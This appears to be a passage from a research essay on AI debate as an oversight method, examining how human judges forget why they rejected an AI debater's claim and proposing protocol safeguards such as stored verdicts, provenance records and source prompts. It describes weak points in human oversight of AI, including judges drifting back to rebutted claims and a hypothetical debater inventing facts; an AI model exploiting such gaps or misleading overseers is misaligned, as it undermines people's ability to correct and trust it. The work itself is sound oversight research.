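Everyone would give a probability before and immediately after the arguments. Half would return after a week and the other half after a month. Each person would return only once, so that a first retest couldn't refresh their memory before a second.

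The order of the retest questions matters. Jacoby and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can sometimes identify a source when asked, but do not think of it while making a decision. Participants should therefore begin with a practical task, such as writing a recommendation about the coating, and then give a probability for A's claim. Researchers should wait until after these tasks to ask them to recognise claims from the case, say whether each came from A, B or the case description, and recall the verdict and the rebuttal. Finally, researchers would ask whether participants had discussed the case or read about the subject since.

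Before participants in the debate group gave their probability, researchers would ask some of them where A's claim had come from and show others B's rebuttal. Comparing these participants with those who received neither kind of help would show why any drift had occurred.

Suppose the debate lowers participants' belief in A's claim from 50% to 15%. The possible explanations then predict different results a month later.

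| Explanation | Belief in A's claim | What participants remember | What lowers their belief again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | Stays near 15% | At least that they rejected the claim | Nothing needed |
| They forget the whole debate | Rises towards 50%, but no higher | Neither the claim nor the rebuttal | Neither kind of help, reliably |
| They forget only the rebuttal | Rises, perhaps above 50% | The claim | Seeing the rebuttal |
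| They stop connecting the two | Rises, perhaps above 50% | Both, if asked | A question about the source |
| The rebuttal's influence fades faster | Rises, perhaps above 50% | Both, and how they are connected | Seeing the rebuttal, more than a question about the source |

The clearest sign of trouble would be participants' belief in the claim rising above that of the group that read no argument. Forgetting everything could only return participants to where they began, so a higher level would mean that A's argument still influenced them after the rebuttal had lost its force. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, and researchers would need to use the memory questions to check whether it was concentrated among people who recognised the claim but had forgotten why they rejected it.

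Earlier research conflicts on whether debate or consultancy should produce more drift. Research on the sleeper effect predicts more drift after debate, because judges in a debate hear the rebuttal after the argument, while judges in consultancy know about the coin toss from the start. Experiments on corrections suggest that people remember a specific reason more easily than a bare warning, which would favour debate. Consultancy might also produce little drift because most participants never discount the argument, which would be less reassuring.

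Researchers should compare whole groups, not only the people who rejected A's claim. Selecting people for their low first answers would produce apparent drift, because unusually low answers tend to rise the next time by chance alone. If researchers want to study those people separately, they can ask for the probability twice straight after the debate, in different words, and use one answer to select people and the other as the starting point.

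The experiment would need more people than most sleeper effect experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, about the gain that Kumkale and Albarracín found under favourable conditions, researchers would need about 250 people in each group at the retest. If the same proportion dropped out as in Pratkanis and colleagues' six-week follow-up, about 340 people per group would have to start. Four groups and two delays would require about 2,700 people, and more if each kind of help had a full-sized subgroup.

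A smaller version could test whether drift occurs by waiting a month and then comparing the debate group with the group that read no argument. It would start with about 680 people, close to the roughly 690 that Carro and colleagues recruited.

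## When would forgetting the source damage an oversight result?

Forgetting damages an oversight result when someone acts on what they remember of a debate instead of looking up what the judge decided. A judge who gives a verdict minutes after a single debate has had little time to forget. An official who relies on the same debate months later, without the transcript, may remember the losing claim but not why it lost. Judges who hear many related debates, and reviewers who work for weeks, face a risk between these two.

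### Which uses of a verdict depend on memory

When a laboratory uses debate to train AI systems, the judge's verdict is stored as a label. If the judge picks debater B, training rewards B. The judge could forget the debate that evening without changing the label. Memory matters only if the debate is so long that the judge loses track of it before deciding, as might happen in the 100-statement debate that Irving and colleagues imagined.

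A judge who hears many debates on related questions also gives each verdict promptly, but has memories of earlier debates. Suppose the engineer rejects A's claim about the bridges, and two weeks later judges a debate about painting a steel pier. One of the systems mentions in passing that the coating speeds corrosion. The claim now feels familiar, and the engineer may accept it as background knowledge if they have forgotten the point about the sea. The opponent may not challenge it, since a debater can win by attacking a different argument.

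One forgotten rebuttal can therefore push several verdicts in the same direction. This is worse for training than the same number of unrelated mistakes, because a system trained on the verdicts can learn to repeat the rebutted claim. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a similar process in AI-written research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

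A review that lasts weeks depends on memory even more, because the reviewer combines many findings into one judgment at the end. Bowkis and colleagues discuss an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence might include honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and AI agents might have produced much of it.

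In such a review, the source of a finding matters even if it is honest, because findings with a common origin may share the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident that the new agent is safe, then reads three reports, each three times as likely to appear if the agent is safe as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three rest on one experiment, they count only once, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A reviewer who remembers the three conclusions but not their common origin will be far too confident, even if every report is accurate.

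Debate does not yet solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues explain that debate breaks a claim down into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. A good memory would not solve it either, because there may be links between findings that nobody knows about.

The risk is greatest when someone acts on an old debate from memory, as the engineer does when writing the maintenance recommendation. That task doesn't require the engineer to check where an idea came from. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as AI agents take over more research, people will act more like a funding body, judging finished work and deciding what to support next. An official in that position might reject a proposal because of a half-remembered objection, forgetting that someone had answered it.

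Bowkis and colleagues also note that a safety assessment could rest partly on surveys of research staff, citing Anthropic's survey about its model Claude Opus 4.6. Such a survey collects people's overall impressions, and claims they once rejected could still affect those impressions.

### What laboratories have documented

All of this concerns proposed uses, since Bodkin and colleagues found none documented in production at a leading laboratory, though laboratories may use protocols like debate without saying so publicly. The published training experiments, such as Google DeepMind's, are the kind of use least exposed to damage from forgetting the source, because an AI model is the judge and its verdict goes straight into training.

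Oversight in documented practice is less formal. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. They quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

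Approving work in this way is more like consultancy than debate, unless a separate system argues against the result. A researcher who later recalls a finding they approved may have no rebuttal to remember. They may also remember less of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others in which people who relied on language models to write essays recalled less.

### A count of 100 rejected claims

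A simple count shows how much forgetting could matter. Suppose a judge rejects 100 claims, of which 80 are false and 20 are true. Some time later, the judge still remembers a share m of them. For a share x of the claims they remember, they have lost the discount, meaning that they no longer recall any reason for the rejection. The number of claims left without a discount is then:

False claims: 80 × m × x

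True claims: 20 × m × x

Every input in the table is an assumption, chosen to show the pattern.

| Claims the judge remembers | Share of those without a discount | False claims without a discount | True claims without a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 7.2 | 1.8 |

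The worst case is a judge who remembers claims well but often forgets the reasons for them. Claims remembered without their reasons are equally rare for a judge who remembers nearly everything, including the reasons, and for one who remembers almost nothing.

The number of stray claims can therefore rise and then fall. If the judge forgot claims and discounts at the same rates as Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan's students forgot facts and their sources, the judge would remember 6.6 false claims without their discounts after 20 minutes (80 × 0.55 × 0.15) and 10.4 after a week (80 × 0.31 × 0.42). If the judge remembered only 5% of the claims after a year, no more than four could be stray. These figures are only a guide, because forgetting which experimenter stated a fact is different from forgetting why one rejected a claim.

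A judge does not necessarily believe a claim that carries no discount. In the month after a correction, Swire-Thompson and colleagues' participants came to believe a net 18% of the false claims they had at first rejected (15.7 points out of 88.3). At the same rate, the judge would go back to believing about 14 of the 80 false claims within a month. But many of the study's claims were familiar myths, and people may go back to a myth more readily than to a claim they first heard in a debate.

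The judge may have two reasons for rejecting a claim, the rebuttal and the knowledge that a system was assigned to argue for it. Suppose the judge remembers half the claims (40 false and 10 true), but has forgotten the assignment for 40% of these and the rebuttal for 50%. If the two kinds of forgetting are unrelated, the judge has forgotten both reasons for 20% of the remembered claims, or eight false and two true. For another 12 false and three true claims, the judge remembers only the assignment, which does not rebut the argument.

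A judge who forgets the whole debate forgets both reasons to reject a claim, the assignment and the rebuttal. If everyone who forgets an assignment also forgets the rebuttal, judges have no remaining reason to discount 16 false claims and four true ones. Two reasons to reject a claim therefore protect judges less than they seem to if both depend on remembering the same event.

Forgetting also matters less when the original verdicts were poor, because it undoes mistakes as well as good decisions. In debates between one true and one false answer, a judge who is right 58% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' main debate group, rejects 58 false answers and 42 true ones in 100 debates. If the judge remembers half of these answers and later stops discounting half of the ones they remember, forgetting undoes 14.5 correct rejections and 10.5 mistaken ones.

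These calculations assume that people forget true and false claims equally. A false claim could be harder to forget if its advocate had to make it vivid, like A's story of the footbridge. If the judge remembered 70% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones, and lost the discount for half of each, the judge would remember 28 false claims and five true ones without a discount. But a sound rebuttal may also be easier to remember than a bad one, which would help the judge keep rejecting false claims.

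### When forgetting does little harm, or helps

The judge was wrong to reject each true claim in the count, so losing the discount is an improvement. Ballot and colleagues' participants gave less weight to a chatbot's sound arguments when they thought it was an AI. If they later remembered the arguments but not who made them, their beliefs might become more accurate. Ecker and colleagues found that discrediting a source also weakens belief in its other claims, which suggests that judges will wrongly reject some true claims and that forgetting the source could correct this.

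Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the claims are about. With 80 false and 20 true claims, forgetting brings back four false claims for every true one, so it does more good than harm only if ignoring a true claim is more than four times as harmful as believing a false one. That is unlikely when the claim is that an AI system is safe, but quite possible when the claim is a warning. If the coating ruins bridges, ignoring A could do far more harm than leaving a few bridges uncoated for another year while someone investigates.

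A judge who weighs arguments on their merits depends less on remembering the source, but only while they remember the merits, and they can forget a rebuttal as easily as a source. Weighing the merits also doesn't help with claims the judge cannot check, such as whether the inspections took place at all, because the source is most of the evidence for those claims.

People forget claims as well as their sources, and a judge who never thinks of a claim again cannot be misled by it. But forgetting protects judges less than recall rates suggest, because people can recognise claims they could not have recalled unprompted. The engineer may forget A's argument and still find it familiar when a contractor repeats it.

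Experts may also keep better track of sources than the students and online volunteers who took part in most of the experiments. They know which journals and colleagues to expect a finding from, and may be suspicious of a claim that doesn't fit any of these sources. Experts also answer for their decisions, and Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked an automated system's output more and deferred to it less.

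People who already know a topic well, though, are among those most prone to a sleeper effect. An expert reviewer also sees far more claims than a volunteer who reads one debate. An expert who stops discounting just 5% of 1,000 rejected claims is left with 50 of them, compared with 10 for a volunteer who stops discounting half of 20.

### May a judge keep a belief after forgetting the reasons?

Even a careful judge will remember some conclusions longer than the reasons for them. Philosophers disagree about what a person should then believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* distinguishes two problems. The problem of forgotten evidence is to explain how a belief can still be justified when the person has forgotten what supported it. The problem of forgotten defeat concerns a person who has forgotten a reason to doubt the belief, called a defeater.

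The engineer has forgotten their evidence if they remember rejecting A's claim but not the point about the sea. If they believe A's claim again because they no longer remember the rebuttal, they have forgotten a defeater.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people may keep beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten. As Feldman (1989) summarises the argument in a review of the book, people generally cannot remember their justifications, and should not try, because doing so would clutter their minds with unneeded information. If people had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs. Harman therefore held that people should abandon a belief only when they positively think their reasons for it were bad.

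Under this principle, the engineer can keep rejecting A's claim after forgetting why. The principle also counts against drift, because a rise from 15% to 40% is a change of view without a reason. But it favours whatever the engineer currently believes, so if they drift all the way to believing the claim without noticing, it supports keeping that belief until they have a reason to give it up.

Peter Gärdenfors defended a similar view. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) quotes his argument that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that the benefit is small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. The benefit may be small for everyday beliefs, but not in debate, where each system's task is to make the judge withdraw the justifications the other has offered.

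Doyle replied that a computer can usefully record reasons even if people do not. He had designed a program that stores each reason in three parts: a list of beliefs that must be present, a list of beliefs that must be absent, and a conclusion. The program holds the conclusion only while some reason for it meets both conditions. For A's argument, the reason would be:

- **Must be present:** the coated bridges rusted faster than the bare ones.
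- **Must be absent:** the coated bridges stood by the sea.
- **Conclusion:** the coating speeds corrosion.

When B points out the location, the program adds "the coated bridges stood by the sea" and drops the conclusion. If someone later deletes the fact about the sea, both conditions hold again and the program restores the conclusion, even though no one has added any evidence for A's claim. The engineer could likewise return to the conclusion after forgetting the fact about the sea but remembering the inspections. Unlike the program, the engineer has no list showing what the conclusion depends on.

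Alvin Goldman argued in 1999 that a belief's past affects whether it is justified now. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee, 2001) quotes his example, in which Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She later forgets where she read it but keeps the belief, and Goldman considers it justified. In a second version, she got the idea from a tabloid that Goldman assumes is unreliable. Her present state of mind is the same, but Goldman holds that her belief is unjustified because it came from a bad source.

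Feldman and Conee answer that Sally is justified in both versions, as long as she knows she is normally careful about her sources. They imagine that she learned about broccoli from the tabloid and about peas from the *Times*, and has forgotten both sources. It would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other, since nothing she is now aware of distinguishes them. Feldman and Conee agree that she does not know that broccoli is healthy, because she is right only by luck.

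Several philosophers side with Goldman on forgotten defeaters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jackson's summary, "garbage in, garbage out", and Senor's view that a belief should not become justified just because a person has kept it. Senor also argues that if forgetting the evidence for a belief does not make it less justified, then by the same reasoning, forgetting the evidence against it should not make it more justified.

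On Goldman's view, an engineer who comes to believe A's claim again is not justified, because B refuted it. On Feldman and Conee's view, justification depends on what the engineer remembers. An engineer who has completely forgotten the debate may reasonably assume that a claim about corrosion came from a report, but one who remembers judging debates about coatings has reason to doubt this, because half of what they read in those debates came from systems arguing for false answers.

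Suppose the engineer remembers 150 claims about corrosion but not where they came from. Of these, 100 came from reports, and 90% of those are true. The other 50 are claims the engineer rejected in debates, and 20% of those are true. In total, 100 of the 150 claims are true, or 67%, compared with 90% for someone who reads only reports. Judging debates therefore weakens a person's grounds for trusting their memory on that subject. In a related point against Harman, Feldman argues that he may trust his memory of who governs New York because he is usually right about such things, but may not go on believing that next Sunday will be sunny if he has neither a forecast nor a good record of predicting the weather.

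McGrath, in *The justification of memory beliefs*, separates whether a belief has a good history from whether a person is justified in retaining it, two questions that the other philosophers often treat as one. This distinction suits oversight well, because an engineer who has forgotten the debate may be blameless in believing A's claim even though the recommendation still rests on an argument that B refuted. An organisation that relies on the recommendation needs the belief to have a good history, so it should not settle for the engineer being blameless.

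Another defence of the forgetful person is that criticising them would serve no purpose. Dogramaci asks whether someone can make an irrational belief rational just by forgetting things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that people call beliefs irrational to make one another's testimony more trustworthy, and that this cannot work on someone who has forgotten how they formed the belief. But an oversight team can expect its judges to forget, so criticising the team beforehand can still work, by changing what it asks judges to write down.

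Forgetting a source can also cause harm without drift. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2017) describes a case in which Brown learns something from a US history textbook and forgets where she learned it. Years later, she discovers that the book is mostly false. Either the discovery makes her belief unjustified and she has no way of noticing, or the belief stays justified and forgetting has kept it from being corrected. Frise presents this as a dilemma for the view that memory preserves justification.

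Forgetting the source can damage an oversight result when that source is later found to be unreliable. Suppose an engineer judges a debate in which system B argues, in rebuttal, that the coated bridges stood by the sea. Three months later, a laboratory announces that B had been inventing the locations of bridges. If the engineer remembers that the rebuttal came from B, they will reopen the question. If they have forgotten, they won't know that the announcement affects their verdict and will leave it unchanged, even if they judged the debate sensibly, their view hasn't drifted since, and they remember the rebuttal itself perfectly.

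## Which protocol designs would keep rejected AI claims discounted?

The safest designs store the verdict as soon as the judge gives it and show a claim's history to anyone about to use the claim, so they do not depend on the judge's memory. Other designs help judges remember, and the best tested is asking people where a memory came from before they rely on it. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these measures keeps judges rejecting an AI's argument weeks later, so most of the evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses, jurors and writers.

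### Asking where a memory came from

A person who has to name the source of a memory may notice that the source was unreliable. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989, in two experiments that Nuest (1993) describes in *And That's the Way It Was?* They showed people a photograph of a cluttered office, then had some of them read a description that mentioned objects not in the photograph. When asked only whether each object had been in the photograph, these people often said yes to objects they had only read about. When asked instead whether each object came from the photograph, the description, both or neither, the description had no such effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern among 128 older people.

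Nuest repeated the experiment with a week between the photograph and the description, and analysed the answers of 99 students. The table shows the average number of objects, out of eight missing from the photograph, that students said were in it.

| Question | After an accurate description | After a misleading description |
|---|---|---|
| Was it in the photograph? | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Where did it come from? | 0.9 | 1.3 |

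The figures support a weaker claim than Nuest's conclusion that the source question had prevented the misinformation effect. The misleading description added about 0.8 errors with the yes-or-no question and 0.4 with the source question, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The source question also reduced errors among students who had read nothing misleading, so it seems to have made everyone more cautious. That caution also reduced correct answers, since students correctly placed 3.5 of the eight objects that appeared only in the photograph with the yes-or-no question and 2.2 with the source question.

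Someone who can look up where a claim came from will discard fewer good ideas. An engineer who can't remember the source of the coating claim can search the debate transcripts instead of discarding the idea, and can do the same for a true fact that came from B.

The source question can't bring back a source that the engineer has completely forgotten. Nuest's students had read the misleading description only minutes before the test, whereas the engineer read A's argument three weeks ago. Warnings may also weaken with time. Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* combined 25 studies in which witnesses learned afterwards that they might have received misinformation. These warnings cut the misinformation's effect by more than half on average, but in experiments that delayed the warning by 24 hours, people could no longer use it.

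A general warning also does little for someone who has been through several similar events. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of similar surveillance missions, followed by another agent's faulty account of the first mission. Some people then read a warning that such accounts can contain mistakes. On a multiple-choice test, people without the warning accepted an average of 0.49 of two invented details, compared with 0.31 for those who were warned. When the false details came from one of the other three missions, the warning made almost no difference (0.34 and 0.31). The warning had no reliable effect on what people recalled without a list of options.

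An engineer who has judged four debates about coatings is in a similar position, because A's claim will feel like something they read about coatings. So the question should name particular debates ("Could this come from the March debate on coated bridges?") rather than warn about AI in general. Smołka and Rubínová note that warnings work especially well when researchers disclose exactly what they did.

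Regular quizzes about old debates might also help people remember where claims came from. However, according to *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested*, a test between two sets of material can improve later memory for sources but also make people more susceptible to misinformation. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable effect of such tests on susceptibility in either direction. Asking about a claim's source when someone uses it has better support than regular quizzes.

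### Naming the assigned role before the argument

A judge who knows from the start that a system has to argue one side can discount each claim while reading it, and may remember the claim together with the system's role. The closest evidence involves a lawyer, who also argues a side whatever the facts. Dodd and Bradshaw, in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed people slides of an accident and then asked questions that presupposed details the slides had not shown. People later "remembered" these details if the questions had no stated source, but not if they came from the defendant's lawyer. In a second experiment, people picked up false details from a neutral bystander's account, but not from that of the driver who had caused the accident.

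These experiments were about details of a scene, which are simpler than arguments. With AI arguments, Orchinik and Rand found that telling people which side the model had to take roughly halved its persuasive effect. However, they measured this only immediately after the conversation.

A label that only mentions AI is less effective. In an experiment with 997 people, an AI byline at the top of a news story did not significantly change the story's credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards lowered it (Long, 2025, *Perceptions of AI-generated news*). This result is a poor reason to reveal the source late, because readers may have been reacting to the concealment, and distrust is most likely to wear off when the reason for it arrives after the message. The effect of early warnings can last through repeated questioning (Tufts Now, 2020, *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation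 Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy*).

The label should therefore state the task, as in "System A has to argue that the coating speeds corrosion", and stay on the screen for every turn. Such a label is easy to display and can stop the engineer from treating A's claim as ordinary advice. But the same kind of label applies to B, so the engineer has to rely on the rebuttal to choose between them.

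### Making the debaters distinctive, and hiding who they are

Two debaters who look and sound different should be easier to tell apart later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people remembered, rather than guessed, who had worded 62% of the sentences they recognised, a far higher share than for the underlying ideas. Many (58%) said they had used features of the writing such as its tone, grammar or length. The researchers suggest marking AI contributions with distinctive colours, animations or ways of interacting, but did not test this.

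In a debate, A's statements could always appear in blue on the left and B's in orange on the right. Giving the debaters different writing styles would be riskier, because Liu and colleagues found that style can sway verdicts. If A wrote warmly and B wrote drily, the engineer might remember more easily who said what but judge the debate less accurately. Colour and position are less likely to persuade anyone, and the software can swap them at random between debates.

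An organisation may also want to hide which models are debating. A judge who has caught one company's model in a mistake may distrust everything else it produces, much as readers in Ecker and colleagues' study extended their distrust of a person to that person's new claims. Hiding the model's identity prevents this, but it also removes a cue that could help the judge remember the source.

The organisation can avoid most of this conflict by hiding the model's name but showing its role. The name is little help in judging whether the coating claim is true, while the engineer can use the role to decide how to treat A's statements. The labels should also differ between debates. If every debate has an "A" and a "B", an engineer who remembers that "A was wrong" may apply that memory to the A in a different debate, so labels such as "for the coating claim" and "against the coating claim" are better.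 The organisation should still store the models' names so that, if B's model later turns out to invent the locations of bridges, someone can find every debate it took part in.

Even a judge who remembers perfectly who said what may forget why it was wrong.

### Writing down why a claim failed

Mock jurors who took notes recalled more of the trial than those who did not, according to several studies described in *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* (Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues, 2019). Having their notes during the memory test added no significant benefit, so note-taking may help mainly because jurors organise the evidence as they write. *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials* draws the same conclusion.

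The notes themselves may still be useful to the engineer. A mock juror who has just watched a trial remembers much of it, so rereading notes should matter more after three weeks.

But ordinary notes leave out a lot. Lorek and colleagues had 60 students take notes on videos of two trials, watched a week apart. The students wrote down 18% of the information in the criminal trial and 12% in the civil trial. On average, they noted 14 of the 28 pieces of evidence that other volunteers had identified as the most important across the two trials. The notes contained very few errors, but students often recorded a fact without saying who had stated it.

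Debate judges would avoid doing the same if they filled in a short form with the claim in the debater's exact words, the debater's role, their verdict and their reason. The engineer would copy A's sentence about the inspections and add, in their own words, "All the coated bridges stood by the sea, and salt speeds rust." Copying the claim preserves its source, and writing the reason makes the engineer think about it. The form also fits Wahlheim and colleagues' finding that people remembered corrections best when the corrections gave both the false detail and the true one.

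The form also needs a "not answered" entry for arguments that nobody answered, such as A's story about the rusted footbridge. This entry at least shows that the judge never accepted the argument.

Filling in the form takes time, and a judge who misunderstood the rebuttal will record a bad reason. Nobody seems to have tested such forms with AI arguments or compared them with free-form notes after several weeks.

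### Storing the verdict and treating it as final

The measures so far can all fail if the judge forgets despite them. The remaining measures can work even for a judge who has forgotten the whole debate.

The simplest design stores the judge's probability as soon as they give it. Debate protocols already collect this number, so the only addition is a rule against changing it just because someone has come to feel differently. If the engineer settles on 15%, the record still shows 15% three weeks later, whatever the engineer believes by then.

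Treating verdicts as final also preserves mistakes, and 42% of judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate group gave the wrong answer. Letting judges revise their verdicts whenever they liked would allow drift again. A reasonable compromise is to reopen a case only when someone produces new evidence or finds an error in the transcript. A different judge would then read the transcript and any new evidence, and give a probability before seeing the first judge's.

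A stored verdict does nothing, however, for an engineer who writes the recommendation from memory.

### Records that come back with the claim

A provenance record notes who made a claim, in what role, and how the judge ruled on it. It is more useful if it appears whenever the claim does, so nobody has to remember to look for it.

Writing software already does part of this. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a text editor that stores a writer's requests to a language model and the replies. The editor highlights AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green. A timeline shows when the writer used the AI, and pointing at an entry brings up the request and the passage connected to it.

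The green highlighting matters because reworded AI ideas are the ones people most often mistake for their own. Hoque and colleagues included it after reviewing the rules of publishers and professional bodies, some of which require writers to acknowledge an AI's ideas even if they use none of its wording.

Thirteen creative writers used HaLLMark to write a short story. It encouraged them to evaluate the AI's contributions from the start, and they felt more in control of the text. Hoque and colleagues did not test what the writers remembered. *The AI Memory Gap* points out that a log may not improve memory, but people can go back to it. Being able to check the log would be enough for oversight.

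A debate archive would be harder to build than HaLLMark, which only has to follow text inside one editor. The engineer reads A's claim in one program and writes the recommendation in another, probably in different words, so the software has to recognise a paraphrase. The engineer then has to notice the record. In König and colleagues' study, 41.5% of readers later reported the note about the author. If the software recognised 80% of returning claims and people noticed records at that rate, the engineer would notice a record for about 33% of returning claims (0.8 × 0.415). If the software made the engineer respond before continuing, the figure could approach 80%. People would learn to click through the interruptions if there were too many, so the software should interrupt only for claims that affect a decision.

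Showing someone a rejected claim again also makes it more familiar, and familiar claims seem truer. A weekly message listing every rejected claim would remind people of claims they might otherwise have forgotten. A record that appears just after an engineer types the claim adds little familiarity, because the engineer already has the claim in mind. Most experiments on corrections have not found that restating a false claim backfires. The record should still give the reason for the rejection next to the claim.

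The best evidence that such records would help comes from the late warnings in Blank and Launay's analysis and the old finding that replaying a distrusted speaker's introduction may restore some of the distrust. A record is more specific than most of those warnings, since it identifies the claim and explains what was wrong with it. But nobody seems to have tested one on a claim from an AI debate.

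### Requiring a source for later decisions

Records help only if people consult them. An organisation can make this more likely by accepting a recommendation only after its author has given a source for every factual claim it depends on.

The rule has to cover all such claims, not just those from debates. An engineer who thinks A's claim came from an inspection report doesn't know a debate is involved, and would see no reason to cite a transcript. Under the wider rule, the engineer looks for the report and can't find it, which is a good reason to search the debate archive.

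No study has tested this idea directly, but Jacoby and colleagues' work on false fame supports it indirectly by suggesting that people make some source errors only because nothing prompts them to check. The rule also takes time, and people can satisfy it without thinking. They might cite a transcript they haven't read, or search until they find some other page about rusty coated bridges. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers often became more confident in a wrong answer after 20 minutes of research.

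Two additions would make the rule harder to satisfy carelessly. Anyone who cites a claim from a debate should also have to cite the opponent's reply, so that readers of the recommendation see both. And an author looking for a claim's source should always search the debate archive, even after finding support elsewhere.

### New judges and separate votes

Using a new judge for each related question prevents old arguments from affecting new verdicts, because a judge who has never read about the coating has no rejected claim about it to remember. Smołka and Rubínová's results suggest that warnings would not work well. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one case, but did not compare these people with judges who had seen related debates.

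New judges lack experience. Lorek and colleagues found that students noted 16% more correct information at their second trial than at their first, although they recalled no more of it. Replacing a corrosion expert with someone who lacks that expertise would lose far more than note-taking practice.

A simple comparison shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let g be the experienced judge's advantage in accuracy, r the share of later debates in which an old rejected claim comes up again, and d the drop in the experienced judge's accuracy when it does. A new judge is more accurate on average if:

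r × d > g

Suppose the experienced judge has a 5-percentage-point advantage over the new judge but loses 30 points when an old claim interferes. The new judge is then better only if old claims interfere in more than one debate in six. This might happen in a series of debates about the same coating, but probably not across a whole engineering department. An organisation could keep its experienced judges and rotate them between subjects, so nobody judges two debates on the same coating.

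Separate votes protect against another person's faulty memory, because people who discuss an event take on one another's errors. In *Protecting against misinformation*, pairs of people looked at the same screen but saw different versions of a crime, then answered questions about it together. An extended warning before the individual memory test eliminated the resulting errors, while two other techniques only reduced them. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a mock-jury study, false statements made during deliberation affected which details jurors accepted as trial evidence, but not their answers on a recall test.

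A majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge only if the judges don't all make the same errors. If they talk first and all adopt one judge's view, the group does no better than that judge, so judges should record their votes before any discussion. Voting also doesn't help if the judges have all forgotten the same rebuttal from an earlier debate, so they should not have judged the same cases before. Using three judges triples the cost of a verdict, and voting doesn't stop each judge's belief from drifting afterwards.

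### Ranking the measures by evidence

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they work, strongest first, not by how much good they would do.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tested with AI arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the verdict at once | Follows from the design | Debate experiments already do it, but without testing later decisions |
| Asking for the source before use | Several eyewitness experiments, though part of the benefit may be general caution | No |
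| Records that return with the claim | 25 studies of late warnings | No; the writing tool had no memory test |
| Naming the assigned role first | Two eyewitness experiments and one on AI persuasion | Yes, but only for immediate persuasion |
| Writing down why a claim failed | Studies of juror notes and of detailed corrections | No |
| Separate votes | Studies of witnesses and jurors who talk to each other | For immediate accuracy only |
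| New judges for related questions | One experiment on similar events | No direct comparison |
| Making the debaters distinctive | Clues that people say they use to identify sources | No |
| Requiring a source for later decisions | Inference from the false fame experiments | No |

The rule about sources comes last because nobody has tested it, but a good protocol probably needs it, since people may not read the stored verdicts and records without it.

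### The coating debate with these measures in place

A combined protocol would use the cheap memory aids during the debate and rely on records afterwards. For the bridge coating, it could work like this:

1. **Choosing judges.** The organisation picks three engineers who know about corrosion but have not judged a debate about this coating.
2. **Labelling the debaters.** A coin toss decides the sides. A's statements appear in blue under the words "has to argue that the coating speeds corrosion", and B's appear in orange under the opposite label. The software hides the models' names from the judges but stores them.
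3. **Debating.** A cites the inspections. B replies that all the coated bridges stood by the sea, and the software displays this reply beside the claim it answers.
4. **Voting.** Each engineer gives a final probability without talking to the others. They answer 15%, 20% and 30%, and the software stores the numbers and the transcript immediately.
5. **Recording reasons.** Each engineer copies A's main claim into the form and explains why it failed. They mark the footbridge story "not answered", and the organisation asks B to respond to it in a further round. If the response changes anyone's mind, the software stores the new probability next to the old one.
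6. **Asking for the source.** Three weeks later, the first engineer types "coated bridges rust faster than bare ones" into a maintenance recommendation. The software recognises the claim and asks where it came from. The engineer answers, "An inspection report, I think."
7. **Showing the record.** The software then displays A's claim, A's assigned role, the three probabilities and the engineer's own sentence about the sea.
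8. **Citing both sides.** The engineer either deletes the claim or cites it together with B's reply. The recommendation uses the stored verdicts, even if the claim now feels 40% likely to the engineer.
9. **Reopening the case.** If someone later inspects coated bridges far from the sea, a new judge reads the transcript and the new results.

The software asks the engineer for the source before showing the record, because otherwise the engineer would read the answer from the screen. Asking first lets the organisation learn how often its judges mistake a debater's claim for a report, which nobody has yet measured. The software could also ask for the engineer's current probability at that point and compare it with the 15% on file to measure drift during ordinary work.

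Step 6 is the weakest point because it depends on the engineer writing the claim down. An engineer who merely feels uneasy about the coating might recommend bare steel "to be on the safe side" without mentioning rust, which would leave the software nothing to match. The recommendation form should therefore include a field for the reasons against each option the engineer turned down.
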